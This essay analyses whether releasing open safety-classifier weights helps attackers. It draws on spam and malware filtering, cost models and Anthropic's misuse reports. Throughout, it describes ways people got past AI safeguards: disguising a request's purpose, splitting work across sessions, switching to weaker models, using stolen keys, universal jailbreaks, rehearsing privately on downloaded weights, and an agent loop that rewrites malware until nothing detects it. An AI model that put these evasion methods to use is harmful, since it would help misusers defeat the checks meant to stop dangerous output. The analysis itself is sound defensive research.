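Reddit published most of the code for its site in 2008 but withheld the parts that fought spam and vote cheating, to avoid helping people get around them. Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023 but left out anything it thought would weaken its protection against bad actors. It released the training code for several models that detect abusive or sexual content, but withheld other models and rules because people actively try to defeat them.

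Neither Reddit nor Twitter showed that withholding its anti-abuse code worked. Spammers could still post and see what stayed up, much as they had tested AOL's secret filter. But both companies ran their defences on their own servers, so they kept the usual advantages of a closed service, and neither had to supply others with an anti-abuse system. A developer that publishes a safety classifier for small deployers can't withhold the anti-abuse part, because that is the whole product.

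### How far the comparison holds

Spam filters and malware detectors resemble safety classifiers in that an attacker has to disguise something without ruining it. Altered malware must still run, spam must still persuade someone to buy, and a disallowed request must still make sense to the main model. Elastic notes that changing a single byte can break a program, so malware may be harder to disguise than language, which people can rephrase in many ways.

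The biggest difference between spammers and people who misuse AI systems is how many successes they need. Spammers make money by sending huge numbers of messages, which gives the filter's owner time to react. Suppose a filter learns to block a new kind of spam after 10,000 copies have got through. A spammer who planned to send 10 million loses 99.9% of the campaign. But someone who wants one harmful answer from an AI system needs to get past the filter only once, and a later fix doesn't undo that. Fast updates therefore protect much less against that person than the spam record suggests. They help more against people who need many answers, such as the would-be weapon-makers Anthropic has in mind.

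#### How often the filter changes

SpamAssassin's developers rely on fast updates to make up for publishing their rules. SpamAssassin's *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend* describes a system that tests rules and builds updates every night, and Fedora's *Spamassassin Rules Updates* shows that Fedora Linux installs them once a day by default. Open guards have no such system. Their developers release a new version every year or so, and many deployers seem slow to install it, judging by the downloads of Meta's original Prompt Guard.

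A safety classifier is also harder to update in small steps than a list of malware signatures, which are patterns that identify known malware. ClamAV, a free antivirus program, publishes its signatures, so a malware author can check a file against them before releasing it. But ClamAV's maintainers can then add a signature for the new file without affecting the others. In a spam filter that adds up scores from many rules, such as SpamAssassin, each new rule affects how much the others should count. SpamAssassin's developers estimated that rebalancing the scores for a whole new set of rules took about four weeks. A neural network is an extreme case, because retraining can change its output for any input.

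Public signatures and public weights carry different risks. A ClamAV signature stops working once an attacker changes the file enough, but it is easy to replace. A classifier's weights may catch rewordings that no signature would match, but they stay in use for months or years, so an attacker who studies them has longer to use what they learn.

#### Evidence that a sender cannot rewrite

Spam filters also use information from outside the message. If a spammer sends mail through other people's infected computers, those machines may end up on a public blocklist, and rewording the message won't take them off it. SpamAssassin's developers call rules of this kind "effectively unevadable". Publishing such rules does little to help spammers, because the protection comes from a list that other people keep up to date.

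An open guard usually receives only a prompt, an answer or an image, all of which an attacker can influence. Without other protections, it will therefore probably perform worse than SpamAssassin has. A deployer can add some of the missing evidence, such as an account's age, how many of its requests the guard has blocked, and whether other accounts send similar requests. Small deployers will find this harder than large platforms do, because they handle less traffic and may not require accounts. They could share lists of abusive accounts or addresses, as email operators do, but someone would have to maintain the lists and correct mistakes.

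## Which attackers would use the weights

Anyone can download an open safety classifier, but the weights help only people who make the effort to use them. Robert Trager defended OpenAI's release on this basis, telling Nolan that determined attackers would succeed whether or not OpenAI published its classifiers, so it is "useful to open-source systems that developers can use for the less-determined folks".

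### Trager's inference

Trager's evidence was the unnamed method that he said got past all the major developers' safeguards around 95% of the time. He didn't say how much effort it takes. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which Trager's initiative posted five days after the article, reports success rates of 94% to 100% against one model each from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. This may be the method he meant, but the only evidence for that is the timing, the institution and the similar figures. None of the four models was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic was guarding with layered classifiers by then, so the paper doesn't confirm his claim about all safeguards.

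Even if the 95% figure is right, it doesn't follow that publishing the weights is harmless. People attack a classifier only if the cheapest way they know costs no more than they are willing to spend. Let W(c) be the number of people willing to spend at least c. Publication then adds

extra attackers = W(cheapest cost with the weights) − W(cheapest cost without them)

Suppose 150 people would spend $50 to get past a classifier, and 20 of them would spend $1,000. If publishing the weights cuts the cost from $1,000 to $50, it adds the 130 attackers who wouldn't have paid the higher price. If an equally effective free jailbreak is already circulating, publication adds nobody.

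Trager wants open classifiers to stop less determined people, but they won't if there is already an easy way past them. Publishing the weights could also create an easy way where none exists. His argument holds only if using the weights takes more skill or effort than those people have, and nobody else does the work for them.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Some evidence suggests that few attackers would make the effort to use the weights. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that attackers beat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore paid little attention to the sophisticated attacks in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

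Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the others and found decades-old tricks.

This sample of uncertain cases would probably miss the best attacks, because a page carefully optimised against the detector should get a confident wrong verdict. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) partly fills the gap with a manual analysis of 6,000 detection failures. It again finds relatively simple strategies, though it warns that attackers may also design pages to attack the models directly.

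Attackers may keep to simple methods to save labour. In the 2021 phishing contest, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the winners were the last to submit their solution and the third-placed team was the first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how much work an attack took. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences on attacking or defending machine-learning models. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

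Apruzzese and colleagues ended their 2023 presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Later papers have mostly repeated their finding. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises it as a failure to identify any attacker who computes gradients, which is a weaker claim than the original paper's title.

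The finding is also a poor guide to open guards, because attackers can't compute a detector's gradients without its weights. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, calls gradient attacks impractical partly because real attackers lack white-box access to the deployed model, but anyone who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard has that access to it.

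Attackers can also use the weights without computing a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best one. Such an attacker would still benefit from a private copy of the classifier, because it returns exact scores and using it carries no risk of a ban. Publication could therefore help even criminals who only know how to run a program and read a score.

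### How offenders got past safeguards

Companies that run AI services have some evidence of how people misuse them. In January 2025, Microsoft sued ten members of a group it calls Storm-2139, alleging a "sophisticated scheme" to bypass the protections around its Azure OpenAI service, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). The most detailed cases are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

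| Who was using Claude | What the safeguards did | How the users proceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Blocked many requests, but not all | Hid the purpose and split the work across sessions |
| A platform serving virologists | Blocked a grant application on making a virus more dangerous | Sent requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models |
| An avian influenza researcher | Kept the work off stronger models | Used two of Anthropic's weakest models |
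| A customer of an unauthorised reseller | Allowed a grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity | Finished it with Opus 5 in about an hour |
| An AI lab copying Claude's reasoning | Rejected most of over 12,000 trial requests | Used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign |

None of Anthropic's accounts of cyber attacks, conventional weapons or biological research mentions a downloaded safety classifier. The people involved mostly disguised what they wanted, used someone else's account or switched to another model. If an unguarded model can do the job, an attacker has no reason to evade a classifier, so the weights are useful only when the guarded model offers something the attacker can't easily get elsewhere.

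These are the cases Anthropic found most notable, and it says they aren't typical. They also come from one company, so they don't rule out that someone has used an open guard model to attack another service.

#### Why private practice would rarely appear

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds misuse through activity on Claude, its own enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. Someone who practised on a downloaded classifier would leave Anthropic no trace of the failed attempts, and might appear in its records only as a user whose first request succeeded. If Anthropic's classifier passed that request, the company might have no reason to look at it.

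Suppose that a share p of offenders practised on an open guard, and that an investigator would recognise this in a case with probability d. The chance that n independent cases reveal no such practice is

(1 − pd)ⁿ

As a hypothetical example, if a fifth of offenders used the weights and investigators recognised this one time in 20, there would be an 82% chance of finding no such use in 20 cases. The chance would be about 1% if investigators always recognised it. The lack of a known case therefore means little unless investigators are fairly likely to recognise such use.

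Investigators sometimes learn about tools that offenders keep on their own machines. Anthropic found that the Yemeni group had built an offline simulation toolkit, and that a Chinese military researcher was running a private model alongside Claude. An offender who asked Claude for help setting up an open guard could be discovered the same way. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that offenders rarely use open guards.

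### Casual users

Someone who tries a few forbidden prompts out of curiosity is unlikely to download a classifier and more likely to copy an input that someone else has posted. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* concludes from Anthropic's public challenge that classifiers make attacks significantly harder for casual attackers. But at least one of the four people who passed all eight levels used a universal jailbreak, which needed no changes from one question to the next. If someone posted such a jailbreak, casual attackers could use it without having the skill to write one.

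Casual users would therefore use the weights indirectly, through ready-made inputs or simple tools that others made with them. The owner of a closed service can look for popular inputs and block them, but a small deployer who runs an old copy of Prompt Guard may never hear about them.

Agents could make casual users less dependent on other people, because an agent can supply the missing expertise. *Claudini*'s agent has already improved gradient attacks on gpt-oss-safeguard. But agents can also probe a closed service, so the question is whether cheaper labour makes the weights more or less valuable. If both kinds of attack need the same labour,

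cost ratio = (labour + accounts and queries) ÷ (labour + computing)

Suppose that probing a service costs $100 in accounts and queries, while attacking a private copy of the classifier costs $10 in computing. If both attacks also need $1,000 of skilled labour, the totals are $1,100 and $1,010, a ratio of about 1.1, and the weights hardly matter. If an agent reduces the labour to $10, the totals are $110 and $20, a ratio of 5.5. The weights save $90 in both cases, but a casual user who would never pay $110 might pay $20.

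This assumes agents help equally with both attacks, which nobody seems to have tested. Still, it suggests that evidence from 2022 about what attackers bother to do could go out of date quickly.

### Skilled criminals

Criminals who could use the weights often have easier options. Anthropic describes a hacker who attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that customers use to reach Claude. Stolen keys let criminals charge their work to someone else and hide their requests among the owner's. A ban also matters less, since the criminal can switch to another key. Practicing on the weights in private would keep attackers from losing accounts to bans, but that helps little if they have a steady supply of accounts.

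Practising on a copy of the classifier is still of some use to attackers, because every blocked attempt on the live system can teach its owner about the attack. Skilled groups do practise on copies of other defences. Anthropic says that one Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, studied a major security product in its own lab and found several unknown flaws. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents changed the malware and tested it again until nothing detected it.

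Neither group is known to have used gradients, and both attacked security software, not safety classifiers. But the Russian group's routine would need little change to work on an open guard, and a downloaded copy would let the group run it at full speed without alerting the deployer. Agents probably make the weights more useful to criminals like these, at least against a deployer who runs the same guard unchanged.

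*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 84.4% had sought help with evading defences, mainly security tools on victims' computers. Technical skill was a weak guide to how dangerous an account was. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The sample excludes attackers Anthropic failed to catch, who may well be more skilled.

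Determined criminals don't always succeed, though Trager's argument might suggest they do. A Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, but never got access. It was trying to get past access controls, not a classifier. Still, a company can sometimes keep a determined group out, so it shouldn't assume that any help it gives such a group is redundant.

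### Teams seeking mass-casualty weapons

Anthropic's biology cases are the closest public evidence on this group, but the people involved were working scientists, and the company doesn't claim they intended harm. In three of the five cases, classifiers mostly let the work through because the same research could lead to a medicine or a weapon. A team with a plausible scientific purpose may therefore have little need for an input that evades the classifier, and so gain little from published weights.

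The other two cases give more reason to worry about publication, because the classifiers made a difference. The avian influenza researcher was limited to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help, much less than its stronger models would have. If an open guard had shown the researcher how to get past the classifier, the researcher could have gained all the extra help that the stronger models would have given. The virologists' platform could switch to another company's model, but a weapons team might not find one that was good enough.

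A well-resourced team could also search without the weights. The AI lab in Anthropic's table tried more than 12,000 techniques on the live service, and Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude on a large scale, used one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. Weapon-makers with similar resources wouldn't need the savings from free software. But Anthropic detected both campaigns, and a secret weapons programme has far more to lose from detection than an AI lab. For such a team, the main benefit of the weights would be private rehearsal.

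Agents make less difference here, since the team can already hire experts. But an agent running on its own computers could help the team keep its secret, because there would be one fewer specialist to recruit and trust.

Rehearsing on an open classifier wouldn't hide the team's later requests to the real service, and it would help only if that classifier resembled the one the team had to get past. The weights of Prompt Guard, which looks for attempts to subvert a model's instructions, would probably reveal little about how Anthropic's classifiers judge a question on influenza. A published version of Anthropic's own biology classifier could help the team far more, even if hardly anyone else downloaded it.
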